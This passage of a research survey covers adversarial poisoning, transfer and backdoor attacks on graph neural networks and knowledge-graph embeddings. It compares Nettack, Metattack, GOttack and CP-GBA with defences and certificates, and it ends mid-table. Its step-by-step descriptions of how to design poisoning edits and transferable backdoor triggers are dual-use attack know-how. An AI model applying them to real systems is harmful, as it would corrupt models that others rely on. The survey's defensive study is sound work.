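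An outsider can't normally tailor an attack to a defence they can't see. Mujkanovic and colleagues acknowledge that this makes ordinary transfer attacks relevant to security. The 7.5% success rate against GNNGuard on Cora is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often an outsider would succeed by running Nettack without considering defences.

A more careful outsider could do better by guessing the defence. Similarity filters are common, and an attacker needs only the features to avoid linking dissimilar nodes. BBGA, the attack based on clustering, already avoids such links without knowing anything about the victim. The attacker could also use a defended model as the surrogate. Mujkanovic and colleagues tested the edits designed for each model on all the others. Edits designed for the victim were the most effective in 15 of 16 cases, but some of the others came close, and those designed against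 ProGNN transferred especially well.

Owners should therefore not rely heavily on keeping a defence secret. Mujkanovic and colleagues published their edited graphs so that others can test new defences on them. If one of these graphs removes a defence's advantage, an attacker can do the same without inside knowledge. Passing the test doesn't prove that a defence is safe, however. SVD-GCN would have passed part of the test if it had not included edits made specifically for that defence.

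### What a certificate proves

Attacks can only give an upper limit on a model's robustness, because a stronger attack may exist. A certificate gives a lower limit by proving that no set of changes within a stated budget can alter a particular prediction. This holds however the attacker chooses the changes, so it also covers attackers with black-box access.

In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) obtain certificates by dividing the training data among many models.

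1. Assign each edge to one of $k$ groups by a fixed calculation on the features of its two nodes.
2. Train a separate GNN on each group, with all the nodes and labels but only that group's edges.
3. Classify each node by a majority vote of the $k$ models.

An edge's group doesn't depend on any other edge, so adding or deleting one edge affects only one model. At worst, that model's vote moves from the winning class to the runner-up. If the winner has $n_A$ votes and the runner-up $n_B$, the prediction is safe against

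$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_A - n_B}{2} \right\rfloor$$

changes, with $n_B$ counted as one higher if a tie would go to the runner-up. Suppose 501 of 800 models vote for one class and 200 for the next. After 150 changes, the vote is at worst 351 to 350, so the prediction stands. For poisoned labels, the method divides the labels instead of the edges.

Graphs have too little data to divide among the models of an ensemble. Splitting Cora-ML's 7,981 edges into 800 groups leaves about ten edges in each, and connections practically disappear beyond 50 groups. Splitting the labels into 80 groups leaves each with about ten labels for seven classes, and the ensemble's accuracy is only about 40%, compared with 79% for a single GCN.

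Gosch and colleagues therefore let each group fill in its own gaps. To add labels, a group spreads the known ones along the edges, then adds the model's most confident predictions. To add edges, it connects nodes that a first model confidently places in the same class. None of this uses data from other groups, so the guarantee still holds. In a comparison of three architectures, filling the gaps raised accuracy without poisoning to about 80% when only the labels were divided, 76% when only the edges were, and 67% when both were.

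### How much the certificate covers

With 800 models, no prediction can be safe against more than 400 edge changes. That is 5% of Cora-ML's edges, the same budget as in the main Metattack tests. But a node reaches this limit only if all the models agree, and most nodes have a smaller margin.

A network that ignores links is also a baseline for the structural guarantee, because no change to the edges can affect it. Such a network is 68% to 74% accurate on the four main datasets. An ensemble that starts at 76% can therefore lose only a few points before the owner would do better to ignore the graph. PGNNCert, an earlier certificate of the same general type, never rose above the accuracy of a network that ignores links.

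Ignoring the graph does not protect against changed labels, so the guarantee is more useful for them. On a two-class version of Cora-ML, 66.5% of the test nodes were guaranteed to keep a correct prediction when 5% of the labels were changed, and 36.2% when 10% were changed. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* reports similar figures, 68.7% and 32.6%, but its method can handle far fewer labels. Guarantees against edge and label changes together are much weaker. On the smaller graphs, the owner can use only about ten groups, and hardly any predictions are guaranteed to survive a single change.

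The certificate depends on several assumptions.

- The attacker can't change features or add nodes, which excludes fake accounts.
- The owner trains the whole ensemble in a fixed, repeatable way. An ordinary GCN gets no guarantee.
- The owner has plenty of labels. The main tests used 30% of the nodes, or 812 for Cora, compared with 140 in the standard task.
- At least 60% of links join nodes of the same class, judging by tests on artificial graphs. The guarantee would still be valid below that level, but too weak to be useful.

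The structural version also becomes too slow on ogbn-arxiv, although the label version still works there.

Gosch and colleagues tried one actual attack, using Meta-PGD to design edits on a GCN surrogate. The edits hardly lowered the accuracy of an ensemble of 800 models. This is encouraging for defence against outsiders, but the edits were not designed for an ensemble, and nobody yet has a good method for designing ones that are. The guarantee holds whether or not the edits are designed for an ensemble.

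### Training against poisoned labels

Certificates reduce the harm from wrong assumptions about the attacker, but they require a different kind of model. *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach, 2026) keeps a single GNN and changes how it is trained. Its method, CoLAT, repeats four steps.

1. Update the classifier on the current labels.
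2. Train a separate detection model to give linked nodes similar vectors if their labels match and different vectors if they don't.
3. Score each labelled node by how badly its links fit this pattern, and select the worst.
4. Give each selected node a different label, the one that most increases the classifier's error.

Training a classifier on constantly changing label errors is meant to keep it from depending too heavily on any one label. If a label was already wrong, changing it may also correct it.

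The table gives a GCN's accuracy in per cent after an attacker changed 10% of the training labels. The attacker used the NTK attack for two-class problems and SMulti for problems with more classes. In both, the attacker chose the changes using simplified models. "Best other" is the most accurate of four earlier defences in each case.

| Dataset | Attack | No defence | Best other | CoLAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
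| Cora-ML | NTK | 64.7 | 67.3 | 77.7 |
| Cora-ML | SMulti | 66.7 | 74.5 | 78.8 |
| Citeseer | NTK | 67.2 | 68.9 | 72.9 |
| Citeseer | SMulti | 67.4 | 71.3 | 71.4 |
| PubMed | NTK | 69.4 | 74.2 | 77.1 |
| PubMed | SMulti | 74.3 | 79.8 | 78.4 |

CoLAT's advantage was often larger under heavier poisoning. When SMulti changed 30% of Cora-ML's labels, accuracy was 67.4% with CoLAT and 35.6% without a defence. CoLAT helped less on ogbn-arxiv under the same attack, raising accuracy from 20.7% to 24.9%.

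One example suggests that correcting labels is not the main reason for the improvement. SMulti had changed 28 labels on Cora-ML. CoLAT corrected ten of them, gave seven others a different wrong label and changed 13 labels that had been right. That left 31 wrong labels, three more than before, but accuracy was 12 points higher. Correcting labels once with the detection model before training also brought much smaller gains than the full method.

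The attacks in these tests predate CoLAT, so the objection by Mujkanovic and colleagues applies here too. An attacker who knew the method might change the labels of neighbouring nodes together, so that they agreed and scored as consistent.

### Knowledge-graph embeddings

Research on defending knowledge-graph embeddings seems to lack an equivalent of the GNN benchmark, a certificate for link prediction and any study that tests a defence against attackers who know about it, though recent work may exist.

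The closest research is on noise. *Performance Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embedding Approaches under Non-adversarial Attacks* (2024) cites methods for training on graphs with accidental errors, including one that accounts for the model's confidence in each triple. Success against random errors is weak evidence of protection against errors chosen by an attacker. CRGNN, a defence designed for random label errors, was usually no more accurate than an undefended GCN in the label-poisoning tests on Cora-ML.

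Xi and colleagues ran the closest test of a defence against poisoning. They removed badly fitting facts from graphs used for multi-step questions, which considerably reduced ordinary accuracy. A similar filter might stop the more absurd triples that CRIAGE adds to a link predictor's training data. Because a deleted triple leaves nothing to filter, it would not stop deletions, which were the most damaging edits in many of the white-box tests.

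Dividing the triples among many models would also cover deletions, since the mathematics of the vote doesn't depend on the type of data. But Gosch and colleagues tested only node classification, and sparsity would probably be an even greater obstacle in knowledge graphs. The average entity in WN18RR occurs in about four training triples, so even with only five groups, many entities would be missing from the training data of most models that had to rank them.

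## Why an attack may fail on a different model

In most poisoning attacks on GNNs, the attacker chooses edits using a surrogate model, so the edits work only if the surrogate and the victim model are similar enough. The argument that these edits should transfer depends on three premises.

1. The surrogate and the victim rank the possible edits in roughly the same order.
2. Training on the edited graph changes both models in similar ways.
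3. The victim's owner trains on the graph as the attacker released it.

### A victim that relies more on its own features

The seven-node graph from the section on full access shows that a small difference between models can defeat an edit. In that example, each node's value was the plain average of its own feature and its neighbours' features. Linking b to c moved the retrained threshold from 0 to 1/3, above u's value of 0.2, so u's classification flipped.

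Suppose that the victim instead gives a node's own feature a weight of 3/4 and the mean of its neighbours' features a weight of 1/4. After the edit, b's neighbours have features −1 and 1, with a mean of 0, so b's value is

$$\tfrac{3}{4}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{4}(0) = -0.75$$

The threshold moves only to 0.125, midway between 1 and −0.75. u's value is still 0.2, so u stays plus. If a node's own feature has weight $s$, the threshold moves to $(1-s)/2$, and the edit flips u only when $s$ is below 0.6. In the original model, $s$ was 1/3 for b.

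Linking u directly to b works on both models. In the original model, this edit leaves u 0.4 below the threshold, compared with 0.13 for the link between b and c. In the new model, it leaves u 0.025 below the threshold, while the link between b and c leaves u 0.075 above. The direct link is therefore the stronger edit on both models, and only its margin in the original model is large enough for the edit to still work on the new one.

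### A general theory of transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a formula for how much of an attack's effect carries over. Let $\hat g$ be the gradient of the attacker's loss on the surrogate and $g$ the same gradient on the victim. If the attacker makes a small change of size $\varepsilon$ in the surrogate's most harmful direction, the victim's loss rises by about

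$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g^\top g}{\lVert \hat g\rVert} = \varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert\cos\theta$$

The length $\lVert g\rVert$ measures how sensitive the victim is, and $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. The attack does as much damage as one by an attacker with full access if the gradients point the same way, and no damage if they are at right angles. For poisoning, both gradients must account for retraining, as a meta-gradient does.

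An attack may also fail on a different model if the surrogate's loss varies a lot when the attacker trains it on different samples of the same kind of data. The attacker may then find edits that exploit one particular training run.

The formula assumes that the attacker can change every input slightly, but an attacker who flips edges can only add or remove a few whole edges. Whether the surrogate and victim gradients rank the same few edits highest then matters more than the overall angle between them. Suppose the gradients for three edges are 5, 4 and 1 on the surrogate and 1, 4 and 5 on the victim. The cosine is 0.62, but an attacker with one edit would pick the first edge and get only a fifth of the best possible effect on the victim.

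Demontis and colleagues tested the theory on malware detectors and on classifiers of handwritten digits and faces, not on graphs. They poisoned the digit and face classifiers by adding false training examples. For poisoning on digits, the best surrogates were mostly about as complex as the victim, and good alignment mattered more than a stable loss. Evasion attacks generally transferred better when they were built on simpler surrogates. Complex victims were more vulnerable to both kinds of attack than simpler victims of the same type.

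Poison designed on simple linear surrogates also had fairly little effect on neural networks. This matters for GNNs because Nettack and Metattack normally use a linear surrogate, a GCN without its non-linear function. These results suggest that such a surrogate is better suited to evasion than to poisoning.

### Transfer between GNN architectures

In the first tests on graphs, edits that Nettack had chosen on its simplified GCN often worked against other types of model. Zügner and colleagues used them to poison two such models. On Cora-ML, the share of targets classified correctly fell from 82% to 2% for DeepWalk and from 84% to 17% for column networks, which, like GCNs, combine information from neighbours. On PolBlogs, however, column networks still classified 47% of targets correctly after the attack, compared with 6% for a GCN. Nettack's budget in these tests was also large enough for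 many edits to go somewhat beyond what they needed to succeed.

Later studies disagree about which surrogate is best. *TDGIA* (Zou, Zheng et al., 2021) found that a GCN worked best for its evasion attack, which adds new nodes to the graph. *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Cui et al., 2024) ran Metattack as a poisoning attack on several architectures and found that edits designed on a GAT transferred best. Edits designed on the other architectures generally transferred poorly. The hardest victims to attack with transferred edits were GAT and APPNP, a GNN that spreads information over longer distances.

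They measured transfer by

$$\frac{A_{transfer} - A_{own}}{A_{own}}$$

where $A_{transfer}$ is the victim's accuracy under edits designed on another model and $A_{own}$ is its accuracy under edits designed on the victim itself. If these are 66% and 60%, the result is 0.1. A negative result means that the other model's edits did more damage.

Edits designed on a two-layer GCN did more damage to three-layer and four-layer GCNs than edits designed on those models did, while edits designed on deeper GCNs were less effective on shallower ones. Wu, Cui and colleagues therefore advise owners to avoid very large models.

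The advice doesn't clearly follow, because a deeper GCN may be a poor model for designing attacks. Demontis and colleagues also saw cases where attacks designed on a surrogate were stronger than those designed on the victim itself, and suggest that a smoother surrogate can help the search find better edits. In another test by Wu, Cui and colleagues, deeper GCNs were more accurate under attack than shallow ones when the training data grew with the number of layers.

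The disagreement over GraphSAGE is partly about how to measure robustness. Wu, Cui and colleagues call it "highly vulnerable", whereas Ngo and colleagues found it the most resilient of four undefended models. In Ngo and colleagues' study, Nettack's poisoning edits misled GraphSAGE on 48% of targets on average, compared with 53% to 57% for the other three. Wu, Cui and colleagues judged models mainly by their accuracy after the attack, and their GraphSAGE was already inaccurate beforehand. When Metattack changed 10% of the edges in Cora, GraphSAGE ended up less accurate than a GCN but lost less accuracy, falling from 66.2% to 60.3% while the GCN fell from 73.5% to 64.6%. On PubMed, however, GraphSAGE lost 8.8 points and the GCN only 4.9.

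An attack such as PR-BCD can lose its advantage on an architecture other than the one used to design its edits. Ngo and colleagues designed PR-BCD's edits on a GCN and tested them under evasion. Against GCN victims, PR-BCD beat Nettack in 10 of 15 tests on the citation graphs. Against GraphSAGE, GIN and PNA (a GNN that combines several ways of summarizing a node's neighbours), it no longer beat even FGA. The poisoning results on ogbn-arxiv are less consistent. With five edits per target, PR-BCD was again weaker against GraphSAGE than against a GCN, but SGA, which also uses a simplified GCN, was stronger against GraphSAGE.

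### Damage that depends on retraining

An attack that works by distorting training depends most on both models learning similar things from the edited graph. Even two runs of the same architecture can learn different things, as Mujkanovic and colleagues found when they changed ProGNN's random seed.

In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks with Graph Reduction*, Wu, Chow and colleagues (2024) designed poisoning edits on a GCN, with a budget of 5% of the edges, and trained three types of GNN on the poisoned graphs. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each type lost. CS is a graph similar in size to PubMed.

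| Dataset | Attack | GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Metattack | 9.6 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Cora | PGD | 5.9 | 6.3 | 5.1 |
| PubMed | Metattack | 8.1 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| PubMed | PGD | 4.8 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| CS | Metattack | 10.2 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| CS | PGD | 3.7 | 3.3 | 2.7 |

Metattack did more damage than PGD to the GCN on every dataset, but on PubMed and CS it did less damage to the GAT. PGD's effect on the GAT was close to its effect on the GCN throughout.

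An evasion test on PubMed suggests why. A GCN trained on the clean graph was 86.7% accurate on Metattack's edited graph, about the same as on the clean one, but its accuracy fell to 78.1% after retraining on the edited graph. On PGD's edited graph, accuracy was 81.4% before retraining and 81.3% after. Nearly all of Metattack's damage therefore came through training, while PGD's came from false links that were still in the graph when the model classified the test nodes. A GAT may learn different weights from a poisoned graph, but the same false links are still present when it makes predictions. Wu, Chow and colleagues did not test this explanation across architectures, and PGD's effect on GraphSAGE was less consistent.

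### When the owner changes the graph first

Owners of large graphs may shrink them to speed up training. Wu, Chow and colleagues tested two ways of shrinking a graph after it had been attacked. Sparsification removes edges from the training graph, and coarsening merges groups of nodes into "supernodes".

On CS, Metattack lowered a GCN's accuracy from 92.4% to 82.3%. Training on only about a third of the edges brought it back to between 90.5% and 91.3%, depending on the sparsification method. The same step did nothing against PGD, because the model still made its predictions on the full edited graph. Sparsification isn't always dependable against Metattack. On PubMed, one of the four methods, SCAN, lowered the accuracy of a GCN under that attack from 78.1% to 64.2%.

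Wu, Chow and colleagues attribute the recovery to removing poisoned edges, typically about 60% or more of them. But the main tests removed two thirds of all edges, so this share doesn't by itself show that the methods singled out the poisoned ones. Metattack's edits may also work less well when the rest of the training graph differs from the one the attacker chose them for.

Coarsening had the opposite effect on PubMed, where it lowered the GCN's accuracy after Metattack from 78.1% to 61.7%, averaged over six coarsening methods. GNNGuard had resisted the attack completely without coarsening, but one of the methods lowered its accuracy from 84.7% to 48.0%. False links cause coarsening to merge nodes of different classes into supernodes, and GNNGuard can't remove a link inside a supernode. Wu, Chow and colleagues conclude that coarsening amplifies attacks, but in their results the effect depends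 on the dataset and on how much the owner shrinks the graph. When coarsening left about a third of the nodes, it made Metattack more damaging only on PubMed. On Cora and CS, all six methods slightly raised the GCN's accuracy after the attack. But when coarsening left only a tenth of the nodes in CS, accuracy fell sharply under both Metattack and PGD.

An attacker who doesn't know how the owner prepares the graph therefore can't tell whether the preparation will weaken the attack or strengthen it.

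### Features from language models

A victim can also use different node features from the surrogate. Ma, Wang and Yan tested 24 victims, pairing each of eight ways of turning text into features with each of three GNNs (GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE). For comparison, they trained the same GNNs on simple features such as word counts. The datasets were Cora, PubMed, part of a graph of Amazon products (ogbn-products), and part of Tape-arxiv23, a citation graph of computer science papers from 2023 or later.

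The six poisoning attacks all changed the graph's links. Nettack, SGA and NAG-R targeted single nodes, while Metattack, DICE and PGA aimed to lower overall accuracy. Nettack made five edits per target, and every target had more than ten links. Metattack changed 20% of the links. The table shows the relative loss of accuracy for a GCN, in per cent, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as 25. LLaMA-2 and E5-Large are language models that produce the features directly. TAPE uses GPT-3.5 to write explanations of each text, then a smaller model to turn the texts and explanations into features.

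| Dataset | Attack | Simple features | LLaMA-2 | E5-Large | TAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Nettack | 32.0 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 21.3 |
| Cora | Metattack | 7.9 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| PubMed | Nettack | 20.7 | 12.1 | 8.6 | 6.2 |
| PubMed | Metattack | 14.0 | 16.9 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| ogbn-products | Nettack | 11.3 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| ogbn-products | Metattack | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Tape-arxiv23 | Nettack | 17.7 | 18.3 | 13.2 | 12.5 |
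| Tape-arxiv23 | Metattack | 11.6 | 9.4 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

E5-Large and TAPE lost less accuracy than simple features in all eight rows, while LLaMA-2 lost more in two of them. Ma, Wang and Yan attribute the advantage to how well the features separate the classes and preserve information about the links. Their PubMed measurements fit the point about classes. With TAPE and E5-Large, 92% to 93% of the nodes with the most similar features belonged to the same class, compared with 76% for both LLaMA-2 and simple features.

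If a node's features nearly identify its class, the GNN relies less on the links, so false links do less harm. GraphSAGE was the most robust of the three GNNs, and Ma, Wang and Yan suggest this is because it keeps a node's own representation separate from its neighbours'. GraphSAGE is much like the victim model in the small example that gives a node's own feature a weight of 3/4.

The language models' advantage may also come from having seen the older datasets, including the correct classes, during their own training. Ma, Wang and Yan included Tape-arxiv23 because many of the models predate it. They also trained E5-Large on varying shares of the test data. This raised accuracy under attack but hardly changed the relative drop in accuracy, so leaked answers probably don't explain most of the advantage.

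It is less clear how much of the advantage comes from robustness rather than failed transfer. The victim models apparently all trained on the same edited graphs. If those edits were chosen using simple features, an attacker who used the victim model's own features might do considerably more damage.

Language-model features also let the attacker target the text. MAYA, an attack that rewrites sentences, did little harm to most victim models on its own. But when Ma, Wang and Yan combined it with Metattack on PubMed, a GCN with E5-Large features lost another 7.6 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 3.7 for TAPE and 0.7 for simple features.

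### Backdoors

A backdoor transfers only if the victim model learns to connect the trigger with the attacker's chosen class. The attacker doesn't need to change how the model classifies ordinary nodes.

*Transferable Graph Backdoor Attack* (2022) introduced TRAP, an early attempt at a backdoor attack that works on unseen GNNs. TRAP targets models that classify whole graphs instead of single nodes. It uses the gradients of a surrogate GCN to choose which links to change in each graph, so the trigger has no fixed pattern. The attack planted working backdoors in four types of GNN trained on the poisoned data.

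How the victim model is trained can matter more than its architecture, as Liu and Li (2025) show in *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers*. They trained the triggers of three earlier attacks on a supervised GCN for PubMed. One of these attacks, GTA, succeeded on 88.8% of target nodes against a GCN and 88.1% against a GAT, so changing the architecture made almost no difference.

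GTA's success rate fell to 31.5% against GRACE, which uses contrastive learning. GRACE first learns, without labels, to give similar vectors to altered versions of the same node, and a separate classifier then learns from those vectors. Against GraphPrompt, which keeps a pretrained GNN fixed and learns small additions called prompts, the three attacks succeeded 20% to 38% of the time. Random guessing among PubMed's three classes would produce the attacker's class about a third of the time, so there is little sign that the backdoors worked.

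Liu and Li designed CP-GBA to work across these ways of learning. The attacker can see part of the training data, attach triggers to some training nodes and give those nodes the chosen label, but doesn't know which way the victim model learns.

1. Train a GCN on the clean graph, sample small groups of nodes around members of the chosen class, and keep a representative set as triggers.
2. Attach to each poisoned node the trigger whose representation is most similar to its own.
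3. Train a classifier and prompts on the poisoned graph, keeping a pretrained GNN fixed.
4. Adjust the triggers so that more nodes carrying them receive the chosen class, and repeat from step 3.

CP-GBA succeeded on 92% to 96% of target nodes across four datasets, averaged over victim models of all three kinds. The best earlier attack on each dataset reached 63% to 73%. Prompt learning explains only part of this improvement, because the success rate was still 78.5% to 86.9% when Liu and Li trained CP-GBA's triggers on a supervised GCN instead. That preserved more than half of the gain over earlier attacks on three of the four datasets, so starting from real pieces of the graph probably helped a great deal.

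The theoretical argument for the method is weak. Liu and Li argue that, for any output, there is some graph that makes a sufficiently capable GNN produce it. They then treat that graph as the original with a trigger attached. But a trigger of about five nodes can produce only a small range of changes, and the proof doesn't show that the required change is among them.

The tests with prompt-learning victims were also easier than a real attack might be. The attacker and these victims both used GCNs pretrained on Cora, one with three layers and the other with two, so the attacker's model resembled the part of the victim that stays fixed. Many of these victims were poor classifiers. GraphPrompt was only 43.3% accurate on PubMed without any attack, and few owners would deploy such a model.

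## Why an attack may fail on a different dataset

Edits designed on one model can work on another partly because both models train on the same graph. On a different dataset the graph changes too, so it matters what the attacker tries to carry over:

- the edits themselves
- a rule or a learned policy for choosing edits
- a trigger, or a direction in a representation that several datasets share

Reusing the same edits on another dataset makes little sense, because each edit names two specific nodes, such as papers 17 and 2,043 in Cora. Citeseer also has papers with those numbers, but they are different papers, so a link between them would be arbitrary. With images, by contrast, an attacker can add the same pattern of pixel changes to any picture of the right size. The evasion attack in *Graph Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) is "universal" only within one graph. It finds a few "bad actor"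 nodes that can mislead a model about any target in that graph, but another graph doesn't contain those nodes.

A procedure for choosing edits is more portable than the edits themselves. An attacker can run Nettack on any graph that has features and labels. Some attacks learn the procedure. *Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (Sharma, Verma and colleagues, 2023) presents TANDIS, an evasion attack that uses deep Q-learning to distort a target's neighbourhood without knowing the victim model or its task. But a procedure that runs on a new graph may still choose poor edits.

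### When the ranking of attacks reverses

The benchmark by Ngo and colleagues ranks seven attacks on undefended models, with 1 the most damaging. Nettack had an average rank of 1.64 on homophilic graphs but 5.48 on heterophilic ones. The naive attack improved from 6.27 to 2.33. FGA, which follows a surrogate's largest gradient, improved from 3.10 to 1.92, making it the strongest of the seven on heterophilic graphs.

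The next table shows the percentage of targets that a GCN misclassified after poisoning with one edit per target.

| Attack | Cora | Squirrel | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 15.5 | 34.7 | 35.6 |
| FGA | 30.0 | 63.9 | 66.4 |
| Nettack | 33.5 | 2.8 | 7.9 |
| PGD | 31.7 | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| PR-BCD | 32.8 | 70.3 | 64.8 |
| SGA | 29.3 | 53.5 | 51.5 |
| GOttack | 33.3 | 13.6 | 27.1 |

Nettack's 2.8% on Squirrel is so low that retraining alone might account for it. The naive attack ranked fifth of seven on both heterophilic graphs in this test, so its good average rank must come from other victims and larger budgets. Its results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points on Squirrel.

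Heterophily doesn't generally protect undefended models. With one edit per target, the seven attacks misled these models on an average of 34% of targets in heterophilic graphs and 28% in homophilic ones. Five edits raised the averages to 47% and 52%, a smaller gain on heterophilic graphs. A single edit had a surprisingly large effect on Squirrel, given that its pages have about 83 neighbours on average. The GCN probably classifies many of these pages by narrow margins.

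With defences in place, average rates across the five budgets were 16% to 23% on heterophilic graphs and 20% to 41% on homophilic graphs. Ngo and colleagues conclude that heterophilic graphs are more resistant, but part of the difference comes from GNNGuard deleting every link in Chameleon.

Other evidence from heterophilic graphs is similarly limited. *RGDM* (2026) reports results for using Metattack to poison LHS, a GNN designed to be robust on such graphs. Changing 25% of the edges lowered its accuracy from 72.3% to 70.0% on Chameleon and from 38.9% to 35.4% on Actor. These losses are small for such a large budget, but without results for an undefended model, it's unclear how much of the resistance comes from the graph rather than from LHS's design.

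Squirrel and Chameleon also differ from the citation graphs in subject and density, so the benchmark can't show whether heterophily, density or something else reversed the ranking.

### Why a link between unlike nodes can be harmless

In a homophilic graph, a false neighbour from another class pulls the target's average towards the wrong class. In a heterophilic graph, most of the target's real neighbours already belong to other classes, and the model has learned to classify nodes from that pattern.

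In a small example, nodes in class plus have feature 1, nodes in class minus have feature −1, and each node has four links. The model averages each node's feature with those of its neighbours twice, then classifies nodes with a positive result as plus. All links join nodes of the same class in the homophilic version and nodes of different classes in the heterophilic version. The table gives the result for a plus node after the attacker adds one link, with the model unchanged.

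| Added link | Homophilic graph | Heterophilic graph |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| To a minus node with four links | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| To a minus node with no links | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| To a plus node with four links | 1.00 | 0.29 |

Linking the target to a well-connected minus node does the most harm in the homophilic graph but makes the target safer in the heterophilic one. In the heterophilic graph, that node's neighbours are plus nodes, and its value mostly reflects theirs after the first round of averaging. A minus node with no other links has no such neighbours, so linking the target to it still does harm.

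Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, proved a general version of this for targeted evasion attacks on a simplified two-layer GNN. On homophilic graphs, only edits that increase heterophily raise the attacker's loss. On heterophilic graphs, the harmful direction depends on how many links the two nodes have. With $C$ classes, a target with $d$ links and another node with $d_a$ links, the direction can reverse only if $d > C-2$ and

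$$d_a \ge \frac{(d+2)(C-1)}{d-C+2}$$

With five classes, as in Squirrel, and a target with ten links, the other node must have at least seven links for a reversal. The share of links joining nodes of the same class must also be low enough, which means below 16% if both nodes have 40 links. A graph can therefore count as heterophilic without meeting these conditions. For targets with three links or fewer, adding links to unlike nodes remains the harmful choice.

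This theory explains why a fixed rule such as "link the target to another class" can fail on a new dataset. It doesn't fully explain Nettack's failure, because Nettack calculates each edit's effect using a surrogate trained on the attacked graph, and that surrogate could learn the heterophilic pattern. The surrogate's simplicity can't be the whole reason either, since SGA also uses a simplified GCN and misled the victim on more than half of the targets.

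### GOttack's universal pattern

GOttack (Alom, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) is a targeted poisoning attack based on a structural pattern that its designers call universal. They noticed that several gradient-based attacks often chose similar nodes for their edits, and used this to narrow the search.

1. For every node, count how often it occupies each of 73 possible positions, called orbits, in small connected subgraphs.
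2. Keep the nodes whose two most common positions are orbits 15 and 18. Both are at the end of a chain, three or four links from another endpoint.
3. Calculate how adding or removing a link between the target and each of these nodes would change the loss of a simplified GCN, and make the best change.

Alom and colleagues argue that such nodes are on the edge of the graph and far from most targets, so in a homophilic graph they are likely to belong to different classes from the targets. GOttack had the highest average misclassification rate in their tests and took about 55% as long as the fastest rival. The attacker needs the whole graph and the training labels, but no access to the victim model.

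The argument depends on homophily, and Alom and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern is weaker on heterophilic graphs. In the later benchmark, which four of them co-wrote, GOttack misled a GCN less than half as often on Squirrel as on any of the citation graphs. The pattern is therefore "universal" across several attacks and models, but not all kinds of graph.

GOttack still did better than Nettack on both heterophilic graphs, even though the two attacks use essentially the same loss and GOttack considers fewer edits. A narrower search can't normally find an edit with a higher score. This suggests that the surrogate's scores predict real damage poorly on these graphs, and that searching more edits for the highest score therefore doesn't help.

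### Density in knowledge graphs

The best rule for choosing triples can also depend on the dataset. In the score-based attack by Memariani and colleagues, the most damaging score quantiles were usually lower in sparse graphs than in dense ones.

| Graph | Triples per entity | Triples per relation | Most damaging scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| KINSHIP | 103 | 427 | upper, but below the top |
| UMLS | 48 | 142 | upper, but below the top |
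| FB15k-237 | 21 | 1,309 | upper, but below the top |
| NELL-995-h100 | 2.6 | 1,345 | more often low to middle |
| WN18RR | 2.3 | 8,455 | more often low to middle |

One proposed explanation is that a triple's influence depends on how much other evidence the graph contains. In a sparse graph, even a low-scoring triple may be one of only two or three facts about an entity. Corrupting it removes much of the evidence about that entity and adds a false fact, leaving few other facts to constrain the entity's vector.

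The density explanation makes sense for entities but not for relations. Memariani and colleagues say that relations also occur in fewer triples in the two sparse graphs, WN18RR and NELL-995-h100, but their own figures show that WN18RR has by far the most triples per relation and NELL-995-h100 has slightly more than FB15k-237. If density causes the shift, the number of facts per entity is the more likely reason.

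The pattern has exceptions on the sparse graphs, where the most damaging quantile varied more between models and budgets. The type of model also matters, because a false triple changes the vectors differently in a model that adds them than in one that multiplies them. For example, with a 6% budget, DualE lost far more of its MRR on WN18RR than the other seven models, which lost between 13% and 26%. Random corruption also damaged DualE badly there, so much of its loss comes from the model's fragility on that graph rather than from a well-chosen quantile.

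An attacker could count triples per entity without access to the victim and use that ratio to choose a quantile. But Memariani and colleagues found the pattern after testing every quantile on five graphs, and did not use it to predict the best quantile on a new graph. A more direct test would be to remove triples from FB15k-237 at random and see whether the most damaging quantile moves down.

### Directions that several datasets share

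In Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, a theorem about evasion attacks on node features helps to show what an attacker could reuse. For a GCN without its non-linear function, the feature change that moves the output most is

$$\Delta X^\star = \sqrt{\gamma}\;\frac{\tilde D^{1/2}\mathbf{1}}{\lVert \tilde D^{1/2}\mathbf{1}\rVert}\;\mathbf{w}_1^\top$$

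Here $\gamma$ sets the budget, $\tilde D$ contains each node's number of links plus one, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The vector $\mathbf{w}_1$ is the combination of features that the model's weights amplify most. The part with $\tilde D$ sets how much each node changes, and an attacker can calculate it for any graph. A node with 15 links changes twice as much as one with three.

The direction $\mathbf{w}_1$ is much harder to reuse, because a direction in Cora's 1,433 word features cannot be applied to PubMed's 500 features. The attacker also needs both parts. When Mafi and colleagues randomized either one, the damage fell by a factor of four to five on graphs with continuous features.

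Graph foundation models partly remove this obstacle. They are trained on several graphs and then applied to new ones, so they need to convert every graph's inputs into one shared representation. *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (Kumar and Mishra, 2026) tested whether a perturbation designed on one dataset would work on another, though it studied evasion rather than poisoning.

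They designed a single vector on Cora and added it unchanged to representations from other datasets. The vector could point in any direction in one version but had to stay within the 16 main directions of the shared representation in the other. The table gives the relative loss in accuracy, so 0.22 means a 22% loss.

| Budget | Allowed directions | Cora | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
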